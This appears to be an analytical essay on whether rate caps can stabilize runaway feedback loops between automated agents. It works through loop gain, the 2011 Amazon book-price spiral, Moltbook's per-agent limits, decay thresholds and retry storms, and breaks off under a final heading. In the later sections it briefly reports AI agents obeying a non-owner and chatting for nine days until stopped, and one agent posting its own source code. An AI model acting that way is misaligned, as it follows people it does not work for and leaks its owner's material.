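# Whether rate caps can stabilize high-gain feedback loops between agents

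## Rounds, gain and rate in a loop between agents

In a feedback loop between agents, each agent's action influences another agent's next action, and the effects return to the agent that started them. Two shops form such a loop when each one's pricing program follows the other's prices. So do trading programs that respond to price moves they helped to cause, and language models that read and reuse each other's messages. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such a loop can either amplify or dampen what passes through it. Whether a limit on how often agents act can prevent amplification depends on how much a disturbance grows on each trip around the loop and how long each trip takes.

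Here, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and uses the outcome to choose its next action. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define agents built on large language models by a repeating cycle of planning, acting and observing. They find the same cycle in chess engines and rule-based automation, so a one-line pricing rule also counts as an agent.

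*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that now trade assets and meet each other in shared chats, in marketplaces and on social networks built for them. Hammond and colleagues argue that competition favours agents that act much faster than their human overseers. A cap on the rate of action is therefore an obvious safeguard to consider.

### One round and its gain

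A loop is simplest to study near a resting point, a set of prices, quantities or positions at which no agent has reason to change anything. A deviation is the distance from that point. Suppose that A and B are pricing agents and an accident leaves A's price x_0 above its resting value. B moves its own price by b times that deviation. A then reacts by a times B's move, which puts A's price a · b · x_0 away from its resting value. This completes one round, a full trip around the loop, after which A is reacting to the consequences of its own earlier action.

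The loop gain, g, is the factor by which one round multiplies a deviation. For two agents it is the product of their reaction factors, g = a · b. Each further round multiplies the result by g again, so after n rounds the deviation is

x_n = g^n · x_0

The gain g can exceed 1 even when one agent is cautious. If B passes on only half of what it observes (b = 0.5) and A reacts with a factor of 2.5, then g = 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. The individual factors may have units, such as dollars per item in stock, but these cancel around the loop, so g is a pure number.

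With a starting deviation of 100, four values of the gain lead to the following deviations.

| Round | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.25 | g = −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 125 | −125 |
| 2 | 64 | 100 | 156 | 156 |
| 3 | 51 | 100 | 195 | −195 |
| 4 | 41 | 100 | 244 | 244 |
| 5 | 33 | 100 | 305 | −305 |

Five rounds at a gain of 0.8 remove two thirds of the deviation, while five rounds at 1.25 triple it. After twenty rounds, a deviation that started at 100 is about 1 at the lower gain and about 8,700 at the higher one. The loop diverges, meaning the deviation keeps growing from round to round, when the gain g is above 1 or below −1. At exactly 1, the deviation stays the same.

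The round interval, T, is the time one round takes. A rate cap limits how many actions an agent, or a group of agents, may take per unit of time, and so sets a minimum for T. If A and B may each change their price at most once an hour, a round takes at least an hour. The exponent n counts rounds, and neither T nor the cap appears in the equation.

### Reinforcing and overshooting loops

The last two columns of the table hold numbers of the same size, but they come from different faults. With g = 1.25, the deviation keeps its sign and the loop is reinforcing, so a price that is too high leads to an even higher price one round later. Two booksellers' pricing programs once produced a spiral like this. With g = −1.25, the deviation changes sign each round and the loop is overshooting. The agents correct in the right direction but by too much, so the swings widen.

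A remedy for one kind of loop can fail on the other. Suppose a price is 100 above its resting value and an agent moves it only halfway to the value its rule prescribes. In the overshooting loop, the rule prescribes 125 below the resting value, and halfway there is 12.5 below, so most of the deviation is gone. In the reinforcing loop, the rule prescribes 125 above, and halfway there is 112.5 above, so the price still moves away from its resting value, only more slowly.

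The agents' behaviour does not always show which kind of loop they form. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) ran two automated agents on a 5G test network. One protected the response time of a group of users by enlarging the share of radio capacity reserved for them, and the other saved energy by shrinking the total capacity whenever part of it lay idle. A larger reserved share led to a smaller total, and a smaller total led to a larger reserved share. Both reactions are opposing, meaning that a change in one quantity moves the other in the opposite direction. Two opposing reactions multiply to a positive number, so the loop is reinforcing near the resting point, although the agents' conflicting goals might suggest the overshooting kind. In general, the gain is negative only if an odd number of the reactions around the loop are opposing.

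### Many agents

When more than two agents react to each other, a disturbance can return to its source by many paths, so there is no single product to compute. A square table of numbers, called a matrix, replaces it. The entry in row i and column j is the amount that each unit of agent j's current deviation adds to agent i's next deviation, and the diagonal entries are the agents' reactions to themselves. Multiplying the matrix by the list of current deviations gives the deviations after one step, in which every agent acts once.

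Some patterns of deviation change only in size from step to step, each by a factor that is an eigenvalue of the matrix. The pattern whose factor is largest in absolute value eventually dominates the others. That absolute value, the spectral radius, takes the place of g. If it is below 1, every deviation eventually dies out, and if it is above 1, nearly every deviation eventually grows. A positive dominant eigenvalue corresponds to a reinforcing loop and a negative one to an overshooting loop. When two agents react only to each other, a disturbance travels halfway round the loop in one step, so the spectral radius is the square root of the absolute value of a · b. It crosses 1 exactly where the loop gain reaches 1 or −1.

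Consider two agents whose next deviation is in each case 0.6 times their own last deviation plus 0.5 times the other agent's:

```
| 0.6  0.5 |
| 0.5  0.6 |
```

If both agents deviate by 100, each deviates by 60 + 50 = 110 a step later, so the spectral radius is 1.1 and the system diverges. An observer who looked at one agent at a time would find a gain of 0.6 and see no sign of instability. The first few steps can also mislead. If only the first agent deviates by 100 at the start, its deviation runs 100, 60, 61, 67, 73, 81, falling sharply before it starts to grow.

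Woo (2026), in *The Loop-Gain Matrix*, makes this point about leveraged exchange-traded funds. These funds promise a multiple of a stock's daily return, so they must trade in the direction of the day's move near the close. For two such groups of funds, with no negative reactions, the spectral radius is the average of the two own gains plus √(d² + c), where d is half the difference between the own gains and c is the product of the two cross-reactions. It exceeds the larger own gain whenever each group reacts to the other. Woo set up a simulation with every own gain below the danger threshold and the spectral radius above it. Monitoring each product separately classified all simulated paths as safe.

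Replacing the 0.5 in the upper right of the example with zero makes the coupling one-way and cuts the spectral radius to 0.6, because nothing the second agent does affects the first. The first agent still affects the second, and a constant push of 1 on the first eventually shifts the second by 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.4), or about 3.1. Woo finds this pattern in Korea in 2026, where funds tied to the chip maker SK Hynix moved the closing price of Samsung Electronics. By a conservative calibration, about 41% of the variance in Samsung's closing displacement came from SK Hynix. A stable system can therefore be unsafe, because it can still transmit large disturbances.

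Adding agents can raise the spectral radius even if no agent reacts more strongly than before. A standard example is the Cournot model, in which firms selling the same product choose how much to produce given their rivals' output. With a linear price function, a firm's best response to one extra unit from its rivals is to cut its own output by half a unit. If all n firms respond simultaneously, a shared deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2 each round. The multiplier is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four. Two firms therefore settle, three oscillate forever at a constant width, and larger groups are unstable. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces this classification to the economists Palander and Theocharis.

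### Errors among language-model agents

Several models from 2026 apply the same threshold to false claims that spread among language-model agents. In *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that has adopted a false claim drops it with probability δ in each round and passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. While few agents hold the claim, its prevalence grows by a factor of (1 − δ) + βρ per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of the matrix of who reads whom. The claim therefore spreads if βρ exceeds δ. The paper fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for a decentralised layout, so even a single pair of agents that read each other (ρ = 1) would have a growth factor of about 1.35, far above the threshold. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) and *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) also put the boundary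 at a spectral radius of 1.

These thresholds need careful use because the result depends on what goes into the matrix. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, measured how far three language-model agents shifted each other's preferences for certain styles of reasoning, and reported spectral radii of about 1.3 to 1.4 for agents that all evaluate one another. But the matrix has 1s on its diagonal, which is equivalent to assuming that an agent never loses any of a preference by itself. Any positive influence between the agents then pushes the radius above 1, as Liu acknowledges. The excess over 1 is the informative quantity, and whether it reflects real growth depends on how fast preferences fade. Xie and colleagues include that fading through δ.

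A second difficulty is that rising error does not by itself prove that the gain is above 1. The spectral radius describes how an existing deviation grows or shrinks, but agents keep adding new ones. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning (2026)* compared several communication layouts over 100 trials. A chain, with a spectral radius of 1, should have been the most stable, but it accumulated about twice the error of the denser layouts because each agent added random errors of its own. In Jamshidi's experiment with six agents, the rate of false claims in a ring-shaped network under attack also rose, by 18% over five rounds, although the average influence that an agent received from the others was only 0.86.

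### Where growth ends

The gain g in x_n = g^n · x_0 describes reactions to small deviations near the resting point. The equation treats it as constant, but it can change with the size of the deviation. An agent that ignores price moves below 1% and doubles anything larger has a reaction factor of 0 for small disturbances and 2 for large ones. A loop of such agents looks calm until a large enough disturbance hits it. The gain can also fall as the deviation grows. In the model of Xie and colleagues, the early growth factor holds only while few agents have adopted the false claim, because the claim cannot spread to agents that already hold it. In the decentralised layout, the spread ended with about 98% of agents holding the claim.

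Hard limits end growth too, and what happens at the limit depends on the kind of loop. Suppose four Cournot firms have an equilibrium output of 20 each but all start at 30. Their outputs go to 5, then to 42.5, with the deviation multiplied by −1.5 each time. The next step would require a negative output, so the firms produce nothing. Each then responds to the others' zero output by producing 50, after which all of them drop to zero again, and the cycle repeats forever. Liu and colleagues prove that with a floor at zero output these dynamics always end either in equilibrium or in a two-period cycle. A reinforcing loop tends to reach one limit and stay there, unless there are delays. Natanzi and Tang argue that agents in the 5G network, acting on outdated measurements, keep overshooting their targets, and that the capacity limits confine the result to a recurring cycle. They only sketch a proof,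 and the instability it relies on would also allow the system to settle at a limit. The experimental support is modest. The capacity limit moved again during a second period of load in 3 of 5 runs, and never when either agent ran alone.

Divergence therefore means moving away from the resting point, though not necessarily to infinity. A loop may stop growing because it has used up the available capacity or because every agent is already convinced, but that does not make it stable.

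### Loops counted in events

In many loops, the natural quantity to track is the number of events, such as orders, messages or price changes. The equivalent of loop gain is then the branching ratio r, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) describe how an outside event, such as a piece of news, triggers r daughter events on average, which together trigger r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the descendants add up to r / (1 − r). At r = 0.8, an outside event leads to four more events on average, so 80% of all activity is the system's reaction to itself.

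When the ratio r is exactly 1, every cascade eventually dies out, though some become enormous. Above 1, a cascade has a positive chance of never ending. Below 1, the average rate of events is the rate of outside events divided by 1 − r (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013, *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*), so it rises steeply as r approaches 1, from five times the outside rate at r = 0.8 to twenty times at r = 0.95.

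Both teams estimated the branching ratio for a stock-index futures contract with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest version, the extra rate starts at α and decays at speed β, and the branching ratio is α / β. With α = 0.8 and β = 1 per second, the ratio is 0.8 and triggered events arrive after one second on average. Raising α to 8 and β to 10 keeps the ratio at 0.8 but shortens the average delay to a tenth of a second.

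## Why a rate cap slows a runaway loop without stopping it

Slowing a feedback loop means lengthening the round interval T, and damping it means bringing the gain g closer to zero. A rate cap lengthens T by definition, but in the simplest case it does not lower g. Proposals for controlling AI agents tend to treat slowing and damping as the same thing. In their guidance for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues recommend mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, and they expect these delays to both slow and damp feedback loops. They also suggest hard limits on how often an agent may act.

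### The argument

The case against relying on a cap has three premises.

1. After n rounds, a deviation is g^n times its original size.
2. A rate cap reduces the number of rounds that fit into a day.
3. A rate cap leaves g as it was.

If all three hold, a loop with a gain above 1 keeps growing under any cap, and a stricter cap only slows the growth.

The growth law g^n holds as long as the gain stays roughly constant. A loop with round interval T completes t/T rounds in a time t, so the deviation after time t is

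x(t) = g^(t/T) · x_0

In reality the deviation moves in steps, and the formula gives its value at the end of each round. Setting g^(t/T) equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the time in which the deviation doubles:

doubling time = T · ln 2 / ln g

At g = 1.25, the deviation doubles about every 3.1 rounds, or about three seconds if a round takes a second and three days if it takes a day. A cap that multiplies T by ten also multiplies the doubling time by ten. In an overshooting loop, the formula uses the absolute value of g and gives the time it takes the swings to double in width.

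No value of T turns growth into shrinkage, because the growth rate per unit of time is r = ln g / T, and T is positive, so r has the same sign as ln g. Epidemiologists use the same relation, which *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* writes as R_0 = e^(rT), where R_0 is the number of people or animals that one case infects and T is the average time from one infection to the next. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, call the number of new infections per case the strength of an epidemic and r its speed. They note that a strength of 1 and a speed of 0 mark the same threshold. An epidemic that grows slowly because each infection takes months to pass on is still above that threshold, and so is a capped loop with g above 1.

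The argument depends mostly on the premise that a cap does not change g. An agent's reaction factor describes how far it moves in response to what it observes, regardless of when it observes it. A rule such as "list the book 27% above the other seller" has the same factor whether it runs every minute or every month. In Jamshidi's formal model of false claims, the condition for amplification depends on how strongly the agents influence each other in one round, not on clock time. Natanzi and Tang define the gain of their two network agents from the slopes of the agents' responses, and treat the time between actions as a separate quantity. These models assume that agents react the same way after a cap, so they do not prove that real agents do.

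A loop's gain cannot be determined from the growth of a price or a rumour alone. A price that rises 27% a day may come from a loop with g = 1.27 and one round a day, or from a loop with g = 1.01 and one round an hour. A cap of one round a day slows the hourly loop to 1% a day, so that the price doubles about every 70 days, but has no effect on the daily loop. Dushoff and Park find the same ambiguity in epidemics, where a given growth rate implies fewer infections per case if infections follow each other more quickly. Anyone who uses observed growth to set a cap therefore also needs to know the time between rounds.

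### A book for $23.7 million

In April 2011, a researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at UC Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book on fruit-fly development. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy, at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95 (Nanopolitan, *Internet Meme of the Day*, 2011). Eisen began checking the page every day, and his account is in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

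Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitors. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and needed a margin to cover buying one elsewhere if a customer ordered it. Either rule is reasonable against a seller who sets prices by hand.

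The gain is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Both rules are satisfied only when both prices are zero, so the whole price counts as the deviation, and it doubles every 2.9 rounds. Two rounds take bordeebook's price from $2,198,177.95 to about $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen noted at the end of the day after the discovery. Ten rounds multiply the starting price by 10.78, to within $50 of the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93. According to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), Eisen watched the loop from 8 to 18 April, so the ten rounds took ten days.

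The loop was slow for its kind. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sells pricing software, told CNN that automated prices may change a few times a day or a few times an hour. A cap of one price change a day per seller would have been strict by that standard, but it would have made no difference here because both sellers already complied with it. The slow pace also did not help anyone notice the loop quickly. The book originally sold for $32.95, according to AskWoody's *The Making of a Fly*. If the loop started near that price and ran at one round a day, it had been running for almost seven weeks before anyone in Eisen's lab saw the page.

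On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed. Bordeebook's price followed to $134.97, which is again 1.27059 times profnath's. The reset had changed the price and left at least bordeebook's rule in place. With both of the old rules, the number of rounds from $134.97 back to the peak is

ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln 1.268 ≈ 50.8

or 51 full rounds. The table gives the time that a loop with these rules needs, starting from $134.97, under four different round intervals.

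| Time per round | Doubling time | Above $1,000 | Above $1 million | Back to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.9 hours | 9 hours | 38 hours | 51 hours |
| 1 day | 2.9 days | 9 days | 38 days | 51 days |
| 1 week | 2.9 weeks | 9 weeks | 38 weeks | 51 weeks |
| 1 month | 2.9 months | 9 months | 38 months | 51 months |

A cap strict enough to keep the price from doubling within a year would allow about one round every 125 days. Each seller would then change its price about three times a year, which hardly requires software. A larger undercut would have stopped the growth without a cap. If profnath had undercut bordeebook by more than about 21%, instead of by 0.17%, the gain would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen.

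What happened after the reset is less clear than the retellings suggest. Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* reports that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April. Four rounds of the old rules would have brought bordeebook's price to about $349, and those rules never produce $237.19 when they start from $134.97. Three days later AskWoody found only one new copy on offer, bordeebook's, for $976.98. With no second copy to follow, bordeebook's software must have been using some other criterion. The price climbed again after the reset, but the case does not show that the same loop resumed.

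### Caps on each agent and caps on the whole loop

A rate cap can apply to each agent separately or to all the actions in a loop together. The difference is small with two sellers. A round takes at least one day if each seller may change its price once a day, and at least two days if they may make only one change a day between them.

In a chain where every agent waits for the one before it, the slowest agent determines the pace. In the Amazon loop, that was profnath, which updated its price once a day, while bordeebook reacted within hours. A cap on bordeebook alone would have had no effect unless it were stricter than one change a day, even though bordeebook's 27% markup drove the price up. If each agent has its own cap, a round takes at least as long as the longest wait any cap imposes, however long the chain is. If N agents share a cap of C actions per hour, a round takes at least N/C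 hours, which grows with the number of agents.

The gap becomes much larger if any agent can react to what another has done, because a disturbance then does not have to wait for the same agent to be free to act again. Suppose a price has risen above its fair value, and each trading program that acts on it increases the mispricing by 2%. The mispricing doubles after 35 actions. If each program may act once an hour, ten programs taking turns need three and a half hours to double it, a hundred need 21 minutes, and a thousand need about two minutes, without any program exceeding its limit. A cap of ten actions an hour on the whole group would keep the doubling time at three and a half hours however many programs were added, but the mispricing would still grow.

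On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, growth in the number of agents can outweigh limits on each one. In February 2026, Moltbook began limiting new agents to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community in their first 24 hours. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the average number of actions on an agent's first day fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96. An earlier limit on comments barely showed in platform-wide figures because an influx of new agents masked its effect on each one. These data are counts and timings of posts, not measurements of loop gain, so they bear only on how much activity a per-agent cap allows. That amount depends on who can create agents. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each (Fortune, 2026). A person who started 88 new agents on one day could make 264 posts and 1,760 comments that day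 while keeping every agent within its limits.

Reid and colleagues allow for this by proposing limits per agent or per orchestration, meaning a group of agents under common coordination. They also propose tying each agent's identity to a verified person, which would let a platform count all of that person's agents together. Capping a whole loop requires someone who can count every action in it. The operator of a single marketplace can do that, but Reid and colleagues find that on the open internet no platform sits between the participants and nobody has the authority to impose a common limit.

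A cap can also slow some of the paths through a loop and not others. Suppose a loop has a gain of 1.25, and half of the reaction comes back after one day and half after seven days. Dushoff and Park use an equation from population biology, the Euler–Lotka equation, for diseases that pass on partly early and partly late. Applied to this loop, it says that the growth rate r per day satisfies

1 = 0.625 · e^(−r) + 0.625 · e^(−7r)

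The solution is about 0.06, so the deviation doubles in 11.6 days. If a cap of one action a week stretches the fast half of the reaction to seven days as well, the doubling time rises to 21.7 days. Changing the delays cannot end the growth. Whatever the delays, the right-hand side is 1.25 at r = 0 and falls towards zero as r rises, so it must equal 1 at some positive r. Longer delays make that value of r smaller, but it stays positive.

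### What the argument takes for granted

The claim that a cap leaves g unchanged and the loop growing depends on four further unstated premises. The Amazon loop satisfied all four until someone noticed it, which makes it an unusually clean case.

A listed price stays where the seller put it until the next change, so the deviation did not shrink between rounds, and the second seller still faced all of it even hours later. If a deviation does shrink between rounds, as when people forget a rumour or other traders push a price back towards fair value, a long enough wait can cancel the growth.

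A rate cap slows a loop without stopping it when the agents eventually answer every trigger. Profnath's software did so, reacting each day to whatever price it found. An agent that discards triggers it has no time for, or stops replying, passes on less than it receives. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. After about six minutes, it worked out its mistake and ended the exchange.

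Acting less often does not by itself make each step larger. Bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times its competitor's, however long it had waited. But a trading program limited to one order an hour could send larger orders, which would raise the gain.

A slowed loop can continue if nobody intervenes. The Amazon spiral ended because a person saw it, and more time makes that more likely, but a slow loop can also be easy to overlook. In another experiment in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own the agents told two of them to answer each other's messages, with a thought and a follow-up question each time. They kept it up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is fewer than five tokens a minute, far too slow to be affected by any cap that leaves room for ordinary work. Each message led to one reply, a branching ratio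 of 1, so the exchange did not grow, and nothing made it end until the owner stepped in.

A limit on the number of rounds, unlike a rate cap, would have ended that conversation. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 findings from a search for endless loops in real software projects built on language models. Of these, 47 were retries, tool calls or conversations between agents with no limit on their number. In one project, LiteRAG, the planning component keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets a usable one, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. A rate cap would space these calls out but not end them. A limit of ten rounds would stop a loop at any speed. With the Amazon sellers' gain, it would let a deviation grow to at most 10.8 times its original size.

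### Limits beyond the harm

One possible objection is that slowing growth with a cap might be enough, because no real loop grows forever. Buyers disappear, accounts run out of money, and an error stops spreading once every agent believes it.

Nothing in the two pricing rules would have stopped the price of *The Making of a Fly* from growing. The offer became useless once the price was well above what any buyer would pay, which cannot have taken long with used copies at $35.54. From $134.97, the price passes $1,000 after nine rounds and reaches its April 2011 peak after forty-two more. Fortune (2020) remarked that the programs could have gone on until the price was in the billions. At the same rate, it would have passed one billion dollars sixteen days after the peak.

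An agent that keeps calling a paid model is limited only by its owner's budget, and the harm is using that budget up. A rate cap reduces the amount lost per day but not the total. Epidemics behave similarly. As *The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* notes, under standard assumptions the strength of an epidemic determines how many people it eventually infects. With 1.25 new infections per case in a population that mixes evenly and has no prior immunity, about 37% of people eventually catch the disease, whether an infection takes a day or a month to pass on. In the model of Xie and colleagues, a false claim can reach nearly every agent. If the chances of passing the claim on and of dropping it stay the same in each round, longer rounds only delay that outcome.

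Some limits are close to a loop's starting point and do little damage, so a loop that reaches one may not need a rate cap. Designers can also add such a limit on purpose. Rosenman told CNN that the booksellers could have avoided the spiral by giving their software a price ceiling. If bordeebook had set a ceiling of $200, its price would have gone from $134.97 to $171.20 to $200 and stayed there, whether the loop ran one round a day or a thousand.

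## When fewer actions also lower the gain

A rate cap can stop a runaway loop if it also reduces how much of a deviation each round passes on. This can happen because the deviation shrinks during the extra waiting time, or because blocked actions never take place. The two booksellers' prices did not fade between changes, but many other quantities do, including a server's backlog of requests.

### Decay between rounds

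Suppose that causes outside the loop shrink a deviation at a constant rate λ. After a wait of T, a share e^(−λT) of the deviation remains. The agents react to that remainder and multiply it by g, so a full round multiplies the original deviation by

g · e^(−λT)

The loop settles if this number is below 1, which requires

T > ln g / λ

The growth rate per unit of time becomes (ln g)/T − λ. A stricter cap lengthens the round interval T, which shrinks the first term and leaves λ unchanged, so a long enough interval turns growth into decline. In an overshooting loop, |g| replaces g.

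If the gain is 1.27 and a deviation halves every day when the agents leave it alone, the decay rate λ is ln 2, or 0.693 per day. The threshold is ln 1.27 / 0.693 = 0.345 days, about 8.3 hours.

| Time per round | Share left after the wait | Gain per round, with decay | Deviation after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 1.23 | 155 times as large |
| 4 hours | 89% | 1.13 | 2.1 times as large |
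| 8 hours | 79% | 1.01 | 1.02 times as large |
| 12 hours | 71% | 0.90 | 0.81 times as large |
| 24 hours | 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 times as large |

The booksellers' loop had almost this gain and ran one round a day. If something outside the loop had halved the excess in both prices every day, the spiral would have died out.

The threshold depends on the gain and the half-life, which an operator can only estimate. At a gain of 1.5 it rises to 14 hours, and at a gain of 2 it equals the half-life. A loop just past the threshold also magnifies new disturbances. If a disturbance of size 1 arrives every round, the deviation builds up to 1 / (1 − g · e^(−λT)), which is about 48 with nine-hour rounds, 10 with twelve-hour rounds and 2.7 with daily ones.

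The formula also assumes that the whole deviation would fade if the agents waited long enough. Some of it may persist, for example because buyers come to accept a higher price as normal. At a gain of 1.27, no cap can stabilize the loop if more than 79% (1 / 1.27) of a deviation never fades.

In *Lyapunov Conditions for the Input-to-State Stability of Impulsive Systems*, Hespanha, Liberzon and Teel prove a general version of the condition for systems that evolve smoothly between occasional jumps. Their proof uses a single measure of the distance from rest, which shrinks at a rate of at least c between jumps and is multiplied by at most e^|d| at each jump. The system is stable if the average time between jumps exceeds |d| / c. If the measure is the size of the deviation, |d| is ln g and c is λ, so the condition is again T > ln g / λ.

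The theorem restricts only the average rate of jumps, so it allows bursts. In any period of length t, the number of jumps may reach t/τ + N_0, where τ is the average interval between jumps and N_0 is a fixed allowance. Many rate limiters have the same form, with a store of permitted actions that refills at a steady pace. A larger store does not change whether the loop eventually settles, but it can let deviations grow larger first. Ten rounds in quick succession at a gain of 1.27 multiply a deviation by almost 11 before decay has time to reduce it.

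### Corrections that the cap also slows

The threshold holds only if the decay rate λ stays the same when the rounds get longer. In a market, much of the decay may come from other automated agents that sell overpriced assets, and in a group chat it may come from agents that check claims. A cap that covers those agents also slows the decay.

Suppose that the loop with a gain of 1.27 runs one round an hour, and that correcting agents also act once an hour, each time removing 2.85% of the deviation, which would halve it in a day if nothing else acted on it. Each round then multiplies the deviation by 1.27 × 0.9715, or 1.23. If a cap limits every agent to one action per twelve hours, each round still contains one reaction and one correction, so the deviation still grows by a factor of 1.23 per round. If the cap covers only the agents that react to each other, each round contains twelve corrections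 and the gain falls to 0.90.

Mixed cases lie in between. If half of the decay comes from agents under the cap and half from causes the cap doesn't affect, the threshold rises from 8.3 hours to about 15.6. To keep the benefit of decay, a platform therefore has to exempt the correcting agents from the cap, which is difficult if the same program corrects small errors and amplifies large ones.

Hespanha and colleagues also treat the reverse case, in which the deviation grows between actions and each action shrinks it. The system is then stable only if actions come often enough. For example, if a deviation doubles every day and each correction halves it, corrections must come more than once a day on average.

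### Switching slowly between stable regimes

Agents may also change the rules by which they react, for instance by switching strategies or trading partners. A regime is a period in which these rules stay fixed. Even if every regime is stable, switching quickly between regimes can make a deviation grow.

In a model with two agents, each agent keeps half of its own last deviation at every step. In regime A, the first agent also adds twice the second agent's deviation, while the second ignores the first. In regime B, the roles are reversed. Influence runs one way in each regime, so any deviation eventually dies out if the regime stays fixed. But if the regimes alternate at every step, influence runs both ways over time and the deviation eventually grows about 4.5-fold every two steps. With four steps in each regime before a switch, the deviation still grows by just under 1% per full cycle of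 both regimes, but with five it shrinks by about 60%. Slower switching therefore stabilizes this system, even though each agent reacts just as strongly within a regime.

In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that this works in general for linear regimes that are all stable. The dwell time is the time the system spends in a regime before it switches. They require that the number of switches in any period of length t is at most

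N_0 + t / τ_D

where τ_D is the average dwell time and N_0 again allows for bursts. If τ_D is long enough, every deviation dies out exponentially, whatever the value of N_0.

The theorem extends to nonlinear regimes under three assumptions:

- All regimes have the same resting point.
- Each regime has its own measure of the distance from that point, and the measure falls at a rate of at least 2λ_0 while the regime lasts.
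- At any given point, no regime's measure is more than μ times another's.

Hespanha and Morse show that a sufficient dwell time exists but do not give its value. Their assumptions imply that any average above ln μ / (2λ_0) is enough. Switching from one measure to another can raise the reading by a factor of up to μ, and the reading must, on average, decay by that factor before the next switch. The bound has the same form as ln g / λ, with μ in place of the gain.

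The theorem fails if a regime is itself unstable, because a longer stay then means more growth. A system that never leaves such a regime satisfies every limit on switching and still diverges. A loop with a gain above 1 and no outside decay behaves this way. A system that visits an unstable regime can settle if its visits are short enough. In the simplest case, a deviation that grows at rate u in one regime and shrinks at rate λ in the other dies out if the system spends less than λ / (λ + u) of its time in the first regime. Limiting the number of switches does not control that fraction.

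*Stability of interconnected impulsive systems with and without time-delays using Lyapunov methods* proves that large networks of systems with jumps are stable if they meet both a dwell-time condition, which restricts the timing of jumps, and a small-gain condition, which limits how strongly the parts influence each other. Acting slowly is therefore not enough to satisfy the theorem.

### Queued and dropped actions

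Whether a cap lowers the gain also depends on what it does with the actions it blocks. Suppose a loop of messages has a branching ratio of 1.25. If the cap queues excess messages, each one still goes out eventually and triggers its replies, so the ratio stays at 1.25. If the cap drops them, they trigger no replies, and the ratio falls to 1.25p, where p is the share of messages that get through. The ratio is below 1 if the cap drops more than a fifth of the messages.

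Queuing messages can have the same effect as dropping them if they expire. For example, if agents ignore messages older than an hour, one that waits in the queue for two hours triggers no reply.

Dropping actions does not help in the same way if agents respond to a current value instead of to each event. If profnath's software had missed a day, its next update would still have followed bordeebook's latest price, so that round would have taken longer but had the same gain.

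### Retries in computer services

The difference between delaying actions and dropping them is well studied in computer services. A program that gets no answer from a server before a timeout usually sends its request again. These retries hide brief faults, but they also add load, which delays more answers. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common framework for breakdowns of this kind. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock starts an overload that sustains itself after the shock ends.

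*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a retry storm. A server can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, requests time out, and retries push the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load stays at 1,400.

Huang and colleagues examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they found in public reports, and at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade were metastable. Operators reduced the load directly in over half of the cases.

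The same paper proves that if overload can multiply the normal load by at most w, the system always recovers as long as its normal load is below its capacity divided by w. The limit is lower if overload also reduces capacity. With at most two retries per request, w is 3, so a server with a capacity of 1,000 is safe up to a load of 333, whereas no load is safe if retries are unlimited.

Systems often recover at loads well above the level at which recovery is guaranteed. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that handles 10 requests per second and receives 9.5, with a timeout of 9 seconds and up to three retries. A spike to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds filled the queue, which stayed full for the remaining 600 seconds of the simulation. When they throttled new requests to 8 per second after the spike,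 the system recovered quickly, although recovery is guaranteed only up to 2.5 per second.

Without retries, a backlog of 100 requests would have drained on its own in about 200 seconds, because the server finishes half a request per second more than it receives. The throttle, a rate cap, stabilizes the loop in the simulation because the requests it removes are never sent again. Fewer requests mean a shorter queue, fewer timeouts and therefore fewer retries per request.

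### Longer waits and retry budgets

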